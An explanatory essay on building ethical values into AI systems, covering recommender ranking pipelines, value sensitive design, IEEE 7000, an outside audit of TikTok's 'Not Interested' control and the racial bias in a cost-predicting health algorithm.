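# Building ethics into the goals, metrics and feedback loops of AI systems

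## What it means to build ethics into a system

Engineers and ethicists say that ethics is built into an AI system when a moral commitment shapes the parts that determine how the system behaves. Those parts are the data it learns from, the quantity it predicts, the objective it optimizes, the metrics its makers use to judge success, and the feedback loop that turns users' reactions into new training data. The commitment might be to fairness between groups, to users' autonomy (their ability to decide for themselves), or to any other moral value the makers have agreed to respect. The more familiar approach is to design a system for accuracy or revenue, review it for ethical problems when it is nearly finished, and patch it when people complain.

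Those who favor building ethics in hold that such a review comes too late. By the time reviewers see the system, engineers have collected the data and chosen the goal and metrics, so the reviewers can only approve, reject or patch the result. Catapang (2026) makes this argument in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, contrasting "ethics-by-design" with mitigation after the fact and concluding that ethics "cannot be an afterthought". The reasoning is that early faults carry through to the finished system. For example, if a language is scarce in the training data, the model serves its speakers badly, but nobody sees this until after release, and complaints come back slowly. Catapang grants that late corrections are necessary but calls them "inherently less effective" than early ones.

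That is a claim about cause and effect, and Catapang reports no experiment that tests it. Catapang proposes a design that divides a system's life into data collection, training, deployment and monitoring, with three "gates" at each stage. One gate covers measured performance and fairness, another covers legal and procedural duties, and the third covers carbon and water use. A system that fails a gate cannot move on. In a worked example, a support chatbot recommends a refund in 65% of cases for one group of customers and 55% for another. Catapang treats this gap of 0.10 as a breach of the 0.1 limit, though it only equals the limit. Catapang also published a plan for evaluating the gates and says their effectiveness remains untested.

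### How a recommender works

In practice, what it means to build ethics into a system depends on how the system works. Recommender systems are software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts, videos, songs, jobs or products. They are a good example because people make a visible choice at nearly every step and at least one large platform has published its code. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), written by a group that included researchers at Meta, Google and Spotify, describes a design that most commercial recommenders share. X's published description of its "For You" feed (X, 2026) covers a real system of this kind. The company first released this version of the code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, and updated it in May.

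Moderators and their software first remove items that break the platform's rules. When a user opens the app, a fast, crude search called retrieval narrows the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. X draws candidates from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from the platform as a whole. To search the whole platform, one model turns the user's history into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. X then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from muted accounts or containing muted words.

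A larger model next predicts what the user would do with each remaining candidate. X's model, adapted from the language model Grok-1, outputs fifteen probabilities per post. Eleven are for actions such as liking, replying, reposting, clicking or lingering, and four are for signs of displeasure: pressing "not interested", blocking, muting or reporting. Actions that users take on items are called engagement. Stray and colleagues add that operators pick these behaviors because they think them correlated with some value, to the user, the company or somebody else, and that the correlation is never perfect.

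The system then boils the predictions down to one number per post:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

Here $P(\text{action}_i)$ is the predicted probability of an action and $w_i$ is the weight the company gives it. X states that likes, reposts and shares have positive weights, and blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. In an invented example, a like has a weight of 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. A holiday photo has a 10% chance of a like, 1% of a reply and 0.02% of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.18. An angry accusation has a 5% chance of a like, 4% of a reply and 0.1% of a report, so it scores 0.05 + 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.35 and ranks above the photo. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, the same predictions give the photo 0.10 and the accusation 0.03, so the photo ranks higher.

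X lowers the scores of authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, and runs a last filter for deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. Many recommenders also re-rank at this point, reordering a list that another algorithm has produced. They do so because some qualities, such as diversity, belong to a list and not to a single article. X's model in particular scores each post independently of the others.

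Then the user reacts or scrolls past. The operator logs the behavior, and engineers train the next version of the model on the logs. When they want to change part of the system, they usually run an A/B test, in which a random group of users gets the change, everyone else keeps the old version, and the team compares the two groups on its chosen metrics.

Industrial recommenders shared this sequence of stages for a decade, according to *TGR* (2026), but newer generative recommenders produce recommendations directly, somewhat as a language model produces words. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) describes an A/B test at the streaming service Yandex Music in which one model replaced more than 15 candidate generators and two ranking stages. Most generative recommenders still serve as the retrieval step of the older design, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026). When one model does everything,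 its developers still choose what to value, but they make those choices in training. The Yandex engineers first trained a separate "teacher" model to capture the preferences of the production ranking system, then trained the live model to reproduce the teacher's scores. To give replies less weight, a company that works this way would presumably have to train again, whereas a company with an explicit formula could edit one weight.

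### Five places where a value can enter

People's judgments about what matters enter the system at five points in the pipeline, whether or not anyone thinks of them as moral judgments.

- Data. The logs over-represent people who react a lot, and the model learns most from them.
- The prediction target, meaning the quantity the model learns to predict. X predicts likes and reports. It could also predict whether users would later call a post worth their time, a question that Facebook has put to users in surveys.
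- The ranking objective, meaning the formula that turns predictions into a score. In the example above, the weight of a reply decides between the photo and the accusation.
- Metrics, the numbers by which people judge whether a system or a change to it is a success. A team that compares A/B groups only on time spent will keep whatever raises time spent.
- The feedback loop. Users can react only to what the system shows them, so today's ranking shapes the data behind tomorrow's.

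Nearly all of these rely on proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about. For example, time spent on an article can stand in for satisfaction with it. A proxy can be less accurate for some groups than for others. Stray and colleagues point out that if older people read more slowly, a metric based on reading time will overstate their satisfaction, and a company that relies on it will overestimate how well it serves them.

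A value can also move from one entry point to another and become harder to see. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that earlier releases of X's code openly contained a preference for Elon Musk's posts. The current code has no such line, and X advertises that it has removed every hand-written feature. But the model learned from likes, replies and reposts, and populist and far-right accounts collect a disproportionate share of those through insult and outrage. On the institute's reading, the slant is now in the trained model. This is an inference from how the model learned. The May release includes only a miniature version of the model, so the code alone cannot show how strongly the live feed leans. Even so, deleting an explicit preference does not make a ranking neutral if the data and the target also contain a preference.

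Built-in ethics, then, means ethical commitments expressed in a system's data, prediction target, objective, metrics or feedback loop. A retrofit is an ethical correction that someone adds to a system whose main design is already fixed. (For most of the paper Catapang uses "retrofit" for something else, the bolting of AI components onto workflows that people designed without them, and applies the word to ethics only in the conclusion.)

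### When a decision is made, and where it acts

The slogan "build it in from the start" combines two ideas. The first is deciding before launch. The second is changing the core of the system, meaning any of the five points above, rather than only the surface. Surface changes are the filters, labels and reorderings that operators apply to the output while the model goes on learning and optimizing what it did before. People confuse the two ideas because early decisions often reach the core and late ones often stay on the surface, but some early decisions affect only the surface and some late ones change the core.

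Stray and colleagues mention a recommender that matches surplus supermarket food with volunteer drivers and local food banks. Representatives of the people affected helped build it, and the designers derived the ranking function from what those representatives said mattered. Their values were therefore part of the objective before the system ranked anything.

Early decisions can also be superficial. Suppose a new video app launches with a filter like the last one in X's pipeline, which removes gore after the ranking is done. The makers considered harm before the app had any users, and they may well have been right to want the filter. But the model still ranks videos by predicted engagement, as it would without the filter.

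A decision about a system's core, meaning what it optimizes, can come after launch. Stray and colleagues work through such a case at length, drawing on their experience inside large companies. The operator of a running news recommender decides that readers should see a wider range of political views. The team looks for ways the plan could backfire, since some people harden their opinions when they meet opposing ones. It asks human raters whether sets of articles include constructive contributions from several perspectives, trains a model on the answers, and adds that model's predictions to the ranking. The team then runs A/B tests. If diversity rises and engagement falls, people inside the company negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. If the company keeps the change, the team sets a guardrail, a limit on how much any later change may reduce diversity, so that colleagues do not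 undo the work by accident.

When most people hear "retrofit", they picture a late change to the surface of a system. Post-processing is this kind of change, because it adjusts a trained model's outputs without changing the model. Researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) built a post-processing tool called Fairmatch, which TU/e's *Why ethics should be integral part of Artificial Intelligence* describes as working on top of any existing recommendation algorithm. It takes the finished recommendations and gives more visibility to good items that the original algorithm had buried. Much of its appeal is that nobody has to retrain anything.

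A late change to the core of a system reopens the main design, so it is better described as built-in ethics that arrived late than as a retrofit. This may be the normal case for a large recommender. Engineers retrain the models and edit the weights for as long as the product runs, so almost every decision on a ten-year-old platform comes late. The software there is easier to change than the agreement among teams about which metrics have to go up. The argument that reviewers arrive after the design is finished is strongest when it is about that agreement. It is also strong where information was never kept, since an auditor in 2026 cannot supply missing records of how a company handled its training data in 2023.

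The line between core and surface is sometimes blurry. X's penalty for repeated authors changes the final score but not the model's predictions. A surface filter also affects the core over time, because users cannot like or share a post that the filter removed, and the next model trains on their likes and shares. But a filter or re-ranker at the end of the pipeline can work only with the candidates that reach it, so if retrieval never fetches posts in a minority language, reordering cannot bring them back. Only experiments can show whether late surface corrections do worse in general.

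Most of Catapang's gates act early, before release, but whether they change the system's core or only its surface depends on what the engineers do after a gate blocks them. When a data gate requires a minimum share of documents in each language, a team that falls short has to collect more, which changes the core. When a deployment gate finds too many harmful answers, the team may only make the refusal templates stricter, which is a surface change.

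### Where the idea comes from

The idea that design carries values is older than machine learning. In his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that technical objects can embody arrangements of power. His most famous example is a set of low bridges over the parkways of Long Island, which Winner said the planner Robert Moses had built to keep out buses and the poor and Black passengers who rode in them. Historians have since disputed that story. A less famous example, the mechanical tomato harvester, suits recommender systems better because it favored large growers in California over small ones without anyone having to intend it.

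Value sensitive design turned Winner's observation about technology into a task for designers. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn developed it at the University of Washington, beginning in the late 1980s and early 1990s, as a method for taking account of the values of everyone a technology affects, including people who never use it. Stray and colleagues present their work on recommender systems as part of this tradition.

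"Privacy by design" is the best-known slogan for the idea. Ann Cavoukian, the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, Canada, developed it in the 1990s as an alternative to treating privacy as an afterthought, which Cavoukian calls "bolting it on after the fact" in *Patience, Persistence, and Faith*. Cavoukian's *Privacy by Design* sets out seven principles, including two that an engineer could satisfy separately. One concerns when privacy is protected, which should be "before-the-fact, not after". The other concerns where, and it makes privacy part of a system's core functionality, "not bolted on as an add-on".

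Another principle is that privacy need not come at the expense of other goals, and that designers should reject most trade-offs as unnecessary. This is harder to apply to a recommender, where a value is often one term in a weighted sum and giving it more weight gives the other terms less. Privacy itself can conflict with usefulness. In an example from Stray and colleagues, a platform that refuses to guess whether a user has a disease also loses the chance to direct that user to help early.

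Ethics by design extends the approach from privacy to moral values generally. In 2019 the European Parliament declared that any AI model in use should have it. Two EU-funded research projects, SHERPA and SIENNA, then developed a method that turns six values (human agency, privacy, fairness, well-being, transparency and accountability) into tasks for each phase of development. The European Commission recommends the method to the AI projects it funds but does not require it. Catapang credits the method with covering the whole life of a system but criticizes it for fixing the list of values in advance, setting no numerical thresholds for the tasks, and being voluntary.

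## From a moral value to a design requirement

The instruction "respect users' autonomy" is too vague for an engineer to know what to build or for a tester to check the result, so somebody has to translate the value into something more specific. Under the title *Design for values*, the philosopher Van de Poel (2024) groups several methods for doing this, including value sensitive design, privacy by design and ethics by design. All of them call for attention to moral values throughout the design process, but they differ on who should choose the values and how much moral reasoning to expect of engineers.

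### Finding out what is at stake

*A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* describes the three investigations that make up value sensitive design, the method Friedman and Kahn developed. Designers go back and forth between them. In the conceptual investigation, the team uses the literature and brainstorming to work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake, and where those values conflict. In the empirical investigation, it takes these questions to the people concerned and sometimes designs the product with them. In the technical investigation, it adjusts the design to support the values and, where possible, ease the conflicts.

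Suppose the makers of a short-video app go through the process. They list autonomy as a value, viewers as direct stakeholders, and the families of people with gambling problems, who may never open the app, as indirect ones. In interviews they learn that viewers do not mind an algorithm choosing for them, but resent it when a topic they have rejected keeps coming back. The engineers then check how the app's "not interested" button affects the feed, and what they would have to change to strengthen its effect.

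In this invented case, the interviews turned a vague value into a complaint that engineers can act on. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* warns that strictly dividing the work into three investigations can obscure this, because it suggests that a team can settle the key values before it understands local needs and practices.

### From autonomy to a button that works

Designers can take the next step with Van de Poel's values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms for a particular setting below them, and design requirements at the bottom. Before moving down a level, they have to decide what the value means, because different meanings can lead to quite different products. Van de Poel's example is privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible and delete it after a while. If it means control, the app needs a screen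 where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If it means that information should flow only where people find it fitting, so that a doctor sees a diagnosis but an employer does not, the designers have to establish rules for sharing it beforehand and build them in.

Autonomy is no clearer. The European Ethics by Design method, for instance, puts under human agency a ban on deceiving or manipulating people, a ban on creating addiction, and a duty to give end users as much control as possible. A feed could have excellent controls and still be very hard to put down. If the designers take only the duty about control, their hierarchy, with a test added at the bottom, might look like this:

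- Value: autonomy, understood as control over one's own feed.
- Norm: users can steer what they see.
- Requirement: a viewer can reject a topic with one tap from any video, and over the next 200 videos the topic's share falls to what a new account would get.
- Test: take accounts with identical histories, have only some of them use the control, and compare the feeds.

The figure of 200 videos and the comparison with a new account are choices, and other designers could defend different ones or meet the same norm with a keyword filter. Van de Poel has called the process "hardly deductive" because more than one specification is possible (quoted in *Refining Value Sensitive Design*). An engineer who wonders why the button has to be one tap away can also work up the hierarchy, from the requirement to the norm and then to the value.

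In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran almost exactly this test on TikTok, from outside the company. They set up automated accounts on simulated Android phones and gave each an interest in cooking, fitness or sports betting. Each account searched for its topic, watched 25 of the results, and then watched every video on the topic among the next 200 in its feed. The feed adapted quickly, and betting made up 44.5% of those 200 videos, compared with 1.5% for an account that skipped everything. The researchers then copied the accounts by replaying their feed history to TikTok's servers, so that they could treat accounts with the same history differently.

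In a preliminary run on cooking, the topic took up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching it, 16% for accounts that skipped it, and 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", which was statistically indistinguishable from its share for an account with no known interests. In fifteen further runs across the three topics, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and no better in five. The button therefore did well at reducing the topic's share, at least for cooking, but it does not meet the single-tap requirement, because TikTok puts it in the share menu or behind a long press, where some viewers may never find it.

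After 200 videos, the researchers had some accounts stop pressing the button and start watching the topic again. In no more than two of the five runs for any topic, the account that had stopped then saw significantly more of the topic than the account that kept pressing. Among accounts that had only skipped, this happened in eleven of the fifteen runs. Kaplan and colleagues call it a relapse. Whether the feed behaved correctly depends on what autonomy means. If the feed should follow what people do now, it did, because the viewer had started watching again. But if a considered decision should outrank a moment's weakness, the feed failed, and it failed badly for someone trying to give up gambling. No test can settle this, so the designers would have to go back up the hierarchy and decide which kind of autonomy they meant.

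The automated accounts were also more single-minded than people, never liking or sharing anything or taking up a new topic in place of the old one. Users have reported that the button does not work. Kaplan and colleagues do not think their results refute these reports, because a drop can be statistically significant and still be smaller than users expected. This is a good reason for the requirement to state how large the effect must be, preferably using a figure that users have agreed to, rather than just that the control has an effect.

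### A standard and a task list

Drawing up a values hierarchy does not oblige a company to act on it. IEEE 7000-2021, a standard from the engineers' association IEEE, sets out a process for a whole organization. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) describes that process from the perspective of two people who worked on the standard, Spiekermann as vice-chair and Winkler as a member of the working group.

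The team begins by discussing three questions, each from a different moral theory, with a broad group of stakeholders. The utilitarian question is what harms and benefits would follow if people used the system at scale. The virtue ethics question is how the system would affect the character of the people it touches in the long run. The duty ethics question is which principles the team considers so important that it wants society to keep them. A team working in a culture with its own ethical tradition can add a fourth question from that tradition. A "Value Lead", who knows both moral philosophy and engineering, guides the discussion but is not "the person in charge of ethics".

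The team groups the answers under core values, such as privacy, and lists specific ways each value could be upheld or undermined, such as a voice assistant recording without permission. It then draws on law and philosophy to fill gaps, because stakeholders rarely think of everything. Executives and stakeholder representatives rank the core values. Next, the team writes "ethical value requirements", for example that users can easily consent to data processing after reading information a layperson can understand. Some of these requirements don't involve software. For example, if a shop's app lets elderly customers summon help, the shop has to employ enough staff to respond.

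For each requirement that needs a technical solution, engineers ask what could prevent the system from meeting it and design a control against each threat. The values hierarchy lacks this step, which would have been useful in the TikTok case. One threat to the feed requirement is that the model treats a single half-watched betting clip as renewed interest. A control would be a rule that a "not interested" stays in force until the viewer lifts it, regardless of watch time. The team records the whole chain, from core value to control, in a numbered Value Register, so anyone can later look up why the company added or dropped a feature.

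The European Ethics by Design method is based on the view that engineers generally lack training in ethical analysis, and that giving them specific tasks works better than asking them to deliberate like philosophers. Its developers therefore did much of the translation from values to tasks in advance. They worked out requirements and then 63 tasks, spread over six phases from setting objectives to testing. One requirement is that people must know when they are dealing with an AI system. While specifying the system, the team adds a way of telling them. During high-level design, it checks every planned feature for anything that users could mistake for a human. Later it builds the notice, and at the end it tests whether users understood it. The team decides how to do each task. The developers recommend bringing in an ethicist for unusual problems, but think routine ones, such as biased data,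 need little reflection.

Fixed lists have a drawback, according to Spiekermann and Winkler. They describe students in Vienna who analyzed a system for tracking elderly customers inside a fashion shop. One group read a list of principles that included privacy, and named privacy as the main issue. Another group, which had not read the list, talked to customers at the shop and found that they cared most about getting help on the spot and would share their location data to get it. The comparison is suggestive but weak as an experiment, because the second group differed from the first both in not reading the list and in visiting the shop. The standard also requires the team to consider law and human rights agreements alongside customers' priorities, so privacy may well end up ranked first again.

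A list is probably more useful for recommenders than Spiekermann and Winkler suggest, because many of the same problems recur across feeds. But it will not specify how far a topic's share of the feed has to fall, or whether watching a clip should cancel a "not interested".

### Whose values count

The methods also differ in who chooses the values. Ethics by Design takes its values from international guidelines, on the grounds that these largely agree. Users of IEEE 7000 collect values from stakeholders, then have leaders and representatives rank them. Value sensitive design relies on stakeholders most of all, and critics have attacked it for that.

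The most common criticism of value sensitive design is that it lacks an ethical theory of its own. *A Novel Pathway* argues that it offers no easy way to distinguish a defensible ethical value from a user preference. *Capability Sensitive Design for Health and Wellbeing Technologies* argues that designers treat what stakeholders value as what they ought to value. *Value-sensitive design and global digital health* mentions authors who count morning tea and a walk in the woods as values. Van de Poel gives a more serious example. Some people think it important to treat others differently because of race or gender, but that does not make discrimination morally valuable.

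Other critics complain of the reverse, that the method assumes universal values too readily. Van de Poel thinks both complaints reflect the same problem, that designers work among people who disagree about morality, and concludes that the method should not be tied to one theory. That is a fair answer to anyone who demands a single theory, but it does not help a team settle a particular dispute. For that, Van de Poel suggests that people deliberate together about whether there are good reasons for each value, rather than count who holds it.

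IEEE 7000 draws on three ethical theories. This should make it harder to overlook a value, but it does not determine which value takes priority when two conflict. The standard gives the people ranking the values a list of criteria for that decision. For example, stakeholders should agree that the system is good for society, and the organization should not use people merely as means. The organization must also be able to commit to the priorities in its business mission. If a company's revenue depends on watch time, this last criterion could lead it to rank autonomy low.

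If designers consult stakeholders and let them negotiate, the visible and powerful ones tend to get their way, and future generations have no say. Designers can look for "value flows", which are features that nearly everyone wants, and avoid "value dams", which are features that some people strongly oppose. Avoiding dams protects a minority from a design it would hate, but it could equally let advertisers block a control that viewers want, so someone still has to judge whose opposition counts.

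Putting an ethics specialist on the team does not remove the difficulty. The review *Ethics and Values in Design* discusses a paper by Manders-Huits and Zimmer on two attempts to do this. The attempts ran into competing values, uncertainty about the specialist's role, and the problem of justifying the specialist's framework.

People who disagree about values can still agree on design requirements. Van de Poel borrows John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same arrangement for different reasons. One person might want a working "not interested" button because it respects free choice, another because it protects people who gamble too much, and a third because annoyed users leave.

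When values conflict, designers have several options. For example, viewers might use the button to remove every political opinion they dislike, in an app whose makers also want people to see a range of views. The makers can put control and diversity on a common scale and maximize the total, or set a minimum for each. They can also redefine one of the values, for instance by letting viewers reject topics but not viewpoints, or look for a new design that avoids the conflict. Setting minimums at least makes the compromise visible, whereas a weighted total can rise even as one of the values almost disappears.

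### Trials of the methods

There is little evidence that any of these methods leads to better systems. Van de Poel admits that there seem to be few good examples of projects that applied one of these methods to several values from start to finish and then evaluated the outcome, and says that no good methods exist for validating whether a design embeds the values its makers intended. This seems right for "autonomy" as a whole, but the TikTok audit suggests that it is too pessimistic for a narrow requirement on a single control.

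The most substantial trial here tested the three questions that IEEE 7000 uses. In *The Power of Ethics*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2023) had 71 information-systems students plan one of three products: an app for bike couriers, a smart teddy bear, or a telemedicine system. The students first drew up a product roadmap, the usual planning tool in industry, based on technological developments, competitors and user needs. After six hours of teaching on the three moral theories, they reconsidered the same product, looking for harms and benefits, effects on character, and principles worth protecting. With the ethical questions, they produced more than three times as many ideas connected to values as they had with the roadmap. The ideas were also more varied and original, and covered harms to a broader range of people.

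Bednar and Spiekermann counted an idea only the first time a student had it, which put the ethical round at a disadvantage. But every student did the roadmap first, and then had more teaching and three sets of direct questions about moral matters. No comparison group did a second round of ordinary planning, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the moral theories and how much from being asked about values again and at length.

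More ideas may not help much if nobody acts on them. In a doctoral dissertation, Bednar reports that participants stayed optimistic about the technologies they had analyzed and largely ignored the critical arguments they had written down. Managers can be just as hard to persuade. In one of the case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler cite, a telemedicine company had already settled its business purpose, and its management showed limited readiness to change it. In another, the technical director of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that the method would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, and said they would "definitely use it again". That is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion, and the estimate also gives an idea of how much work the method involves.

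Software might reduce the effort this work takes. *Multi-Agent LLMs as Ethics Advocates for AI based Systems* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) describes a setup in which four copies of a language model draft ethics requirements together. One writes them, one checks their quality, one criticizes them as an "ethics advocate", and one documents the result. The paper compares these drafts with requirements from interviews of 30 to 40 minutes with a researcher who knew each system. For an app that translates Saudi sign language, the group of models covered 7 of the 13 interview requirements, and a single prompt to the same model covered 8. For a detector of fake reviews, the group covered 7 of 8 and the single prompt 6, so each method covered 14 of 21 in total. The group also produced 16 relevant requirements across the two systems that neither the interviews nor the single prompt had produced,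 compared with 5 such additions from the single prompt.

The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is several generations old, and newer ones may well do better. But one short interview is an easy standard to beat, and the comparison measures how well software can list requirements. People still have to choose among them, and Yamani and colleagues also conclude that the drafts need human feedback.

### Whether a system can embody a value

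If a team has done all this and its button passes the test, does the app embody autonomy? In 2020 Van de Poel extended to AI an account that he and the philosopher Peter Kroes had developed for ordinary objects. On this account, a technology embodies a value if people designed it for that value and if using it properly promotes the value because they did so. A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, despite its makers' intentions, because using it does not promote well-being. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing, because nobody designed it for that.

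The account distinguishes the values designers intend, the values a system embodies, and the values people realize by using it. A "not interested" button that changes nothing shows only that its designers intended to give users control. If the button works but hardly anyone uses it, the app may embody user control that few viewers have in practice.

The condition about intention awkwardly implies that a recommender that regularly traps people in narrow circles of opinion embodies nothing bad if nobody meant it to do so. Van de Poel responds that once a harm occurs systematically, the designers acquire a duty to redesign, and a recommender they leave unchanged fails to embody the good value it should. Companies therefore cannot plead ignorance indefinitely, but his response leaves open how long they can do so.

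A learning system can also lose a value after launch. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, says that an AI system "disembodies" a value it once embodied when it adapts itself so that it no longer promotes that value under normal circumstances. For example, a feed might learn from its users how much a press of "not interested" should count. Many people who press the button later watch the same sort of video anyway, so the next model, trained to predict watching, gives the press less weight. After a few rounds of training the button barely works, even though the designers still want users to have control, nobody has changed the button's code, and the requirement is still in the Value Register.

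This is why disembodying matters in practice. Van de Poel distinguishes consequences that designers miss through carelessness, consequences they could not have known about, and consequences that depend on future events. Careful design at the start helps mainly with the first kind. For the other two, Van de Poel wants people to monitor a system for its whole life and keep older versions they can return to. Van de Poel also proposes "meta-values", such as transparency and reversibility, that apply to how the system changes as well as what it does today. For the feed, this means repeating the test on the button each time engineers retrain the model.

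Van de Poel rejects the alternative of giving AI systems moral reasoning so that they can regulate themselves, partly because artificial moral intelligence was still far off. That reason is less convincing than it was in 2023, now that language models discuss moral questions fluently. The other reason, that more complex systems tend to have more unintended consequences, has held up better.

Other philosophers deny that anyone can embed a value in code. They argue that values are what people regard as important and constantly reinterpret, whereas code is only a string of symbols, so an AI system cannot contain values if "AI" means the code alone. If the term also covers the people and institutions around the code, the system certainly involves values, but as part of social life, where their meaning keeps shifting, and not as components that someone inserted.

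A study of job advertisements supports this. Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker placed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs, and fewer women than men saw it. Advertisers pay more to reach young women, so the job advertisement cost more to show to them. The bias came from the auction, the bidders' priorities and consumers' habits, so an engineer could have searched the algorithm for a preference for men and found none.

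The critics also challenge Van de Poel's account with the example of Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming missiles and which its designers meant to protect lives. They ask whether the system loses that value if attackers find a tactic that gets missiles through, even though its code hasn't changed. The same problem can arise in feeds, where a control that removes betting videos works until betting promoters start presenting their clips as sports analysis. Van de Poel could reply that the circumstances are no longer normal, but if everyone adopts the trick, it becomes normal. The account needs a clearer definition of normal use.

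The objection does refute some common claims. Nobody can certify a system as fair by reading its code alone, and rewriting the code will not always fix an unfair result. A value designed into a system does not stay there by itself. But the critics accept that people have reasons for attributing values to a technology, that some of those reasons lie in how it works, and that redesign can solve some problems. Kaplan and colleagues compared accounts with the same history, and those that pressed the button saw far less of the topic than those that kept watching. The app makers' choices changed what those accounts saw, whether or not anyone says that the app embodies autonomy. The objection does not refute a claim such as "under these conditions, this control has this effect", which is also more useful to an engineer than "this feed respects autonomy".

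Van de Poel accepts the critics' point that values shift in meaning, and has tried to turn it into advice for designers. Society may adopt a new value, as it did with sustainability in the later twentieth century, or an old value may become relevant to a technology that nobody had connected it with. People may also change their minds about how much a value matters, what it means, or what it requires in practice. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, changed what privacy meant. Designers had thought of privacy in terms of information, but people felt intruded upon even when the glasses were not recording.

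Each kind of change calls for a different revision. If viewers could tell a feed in plain words what they wanted, the single-tap requirement would be out of date, but the norm that users can steer what they see would still hold. If people came to think of autonomy mainly as freedom from compulsive use, the norm would need rewriting, and a working button would no longer be enough. A team that has recorded how it got from the value to the requirement can see whether it needs to revise only the requirement or the norm as well.

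## Choosing the data and what the model predicts

Even with a written requirement, engineers must decide before training which behavior to record, whose records to include, and which measurable quantity the model will predict. Developers of language models make similar choices when they filter training text. These choices can determine who benefits from a system, though they can look purely technical because teams often use whatever data they already have. The best-known example comes from American health care.

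### The health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run "care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use software to find the patients who need them most. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. They had information that outside researchers rarely get: the software's inputs, its predictions, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health. Their data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015.

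The software calculated a risk score from a year of each patient's insurance claims, including age, diagnoses, medications and past costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th.

In effect, Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to get the same help. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients with the same score (4.8 compared with 3.8). Their high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia were also more severe.

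The cause was the prediction target. Insurance claims do not record how much care a person needs, so the manufacturer had trained the model to predict how much the person's care would cost in the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care went on to cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, so an auditor who checked only the cost predictions would have found little wrong. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Since all the patients had insurance, Obermeyer and colleagues point to other explanations from earlier research, such as difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' biases. They write that if less money is spent on Black patients who are equally ill, accurate prediction of costs "necessarily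 means being racially biased on health". Leaving race out of the inputs could not help, because the disparity was in the target.

Cost was an understandable choice, because the programs exist partly to save money and sicker people cost more on average. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

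| Prediction target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group, but the model found fewer of the most expensive patients. It found avoidable costs almost as well as the total-cost model did (18.2% compared with 18.7%), and these are the costs that a care program might prevent.

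The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase in the proportion of Black patients, from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure comes from a simulation, not from a new target. The researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill.

Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people enrolled. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another simulation, the hospital enrolled as many people at each level of the old score as before, but chose those with the worst predicted health within each level. Black patients then made up 26.9% of those enrolled, close to the 29.2% reached by ignoring the old scores and enrolling the patients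 with the worst predicted health overall. Adding this correction to the old score could therefore have raised Black patients' share almost as much as replacing the score, but it would have required a second model with a better target.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the target with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the inputs and the training process the same. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The new target changed a core part of a product already in national use, but it did not require a new kind of model.

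### What happened after the study

The paper did not name the product, but New York's insurance and health regulators identified it as UnitedHealth Group's Impact Pro. In an October 2019 letter quoted by Government Technology, they told the company to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The company replied that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not answer the criticism. Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* reported that Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that developed the tool, called the study's conclusions "misleading" because health systems also use many kinds of data other than cost. That is a reasonable point in principle, but at the hospital in the study, doctors' extra information made little difference to who got into the program.

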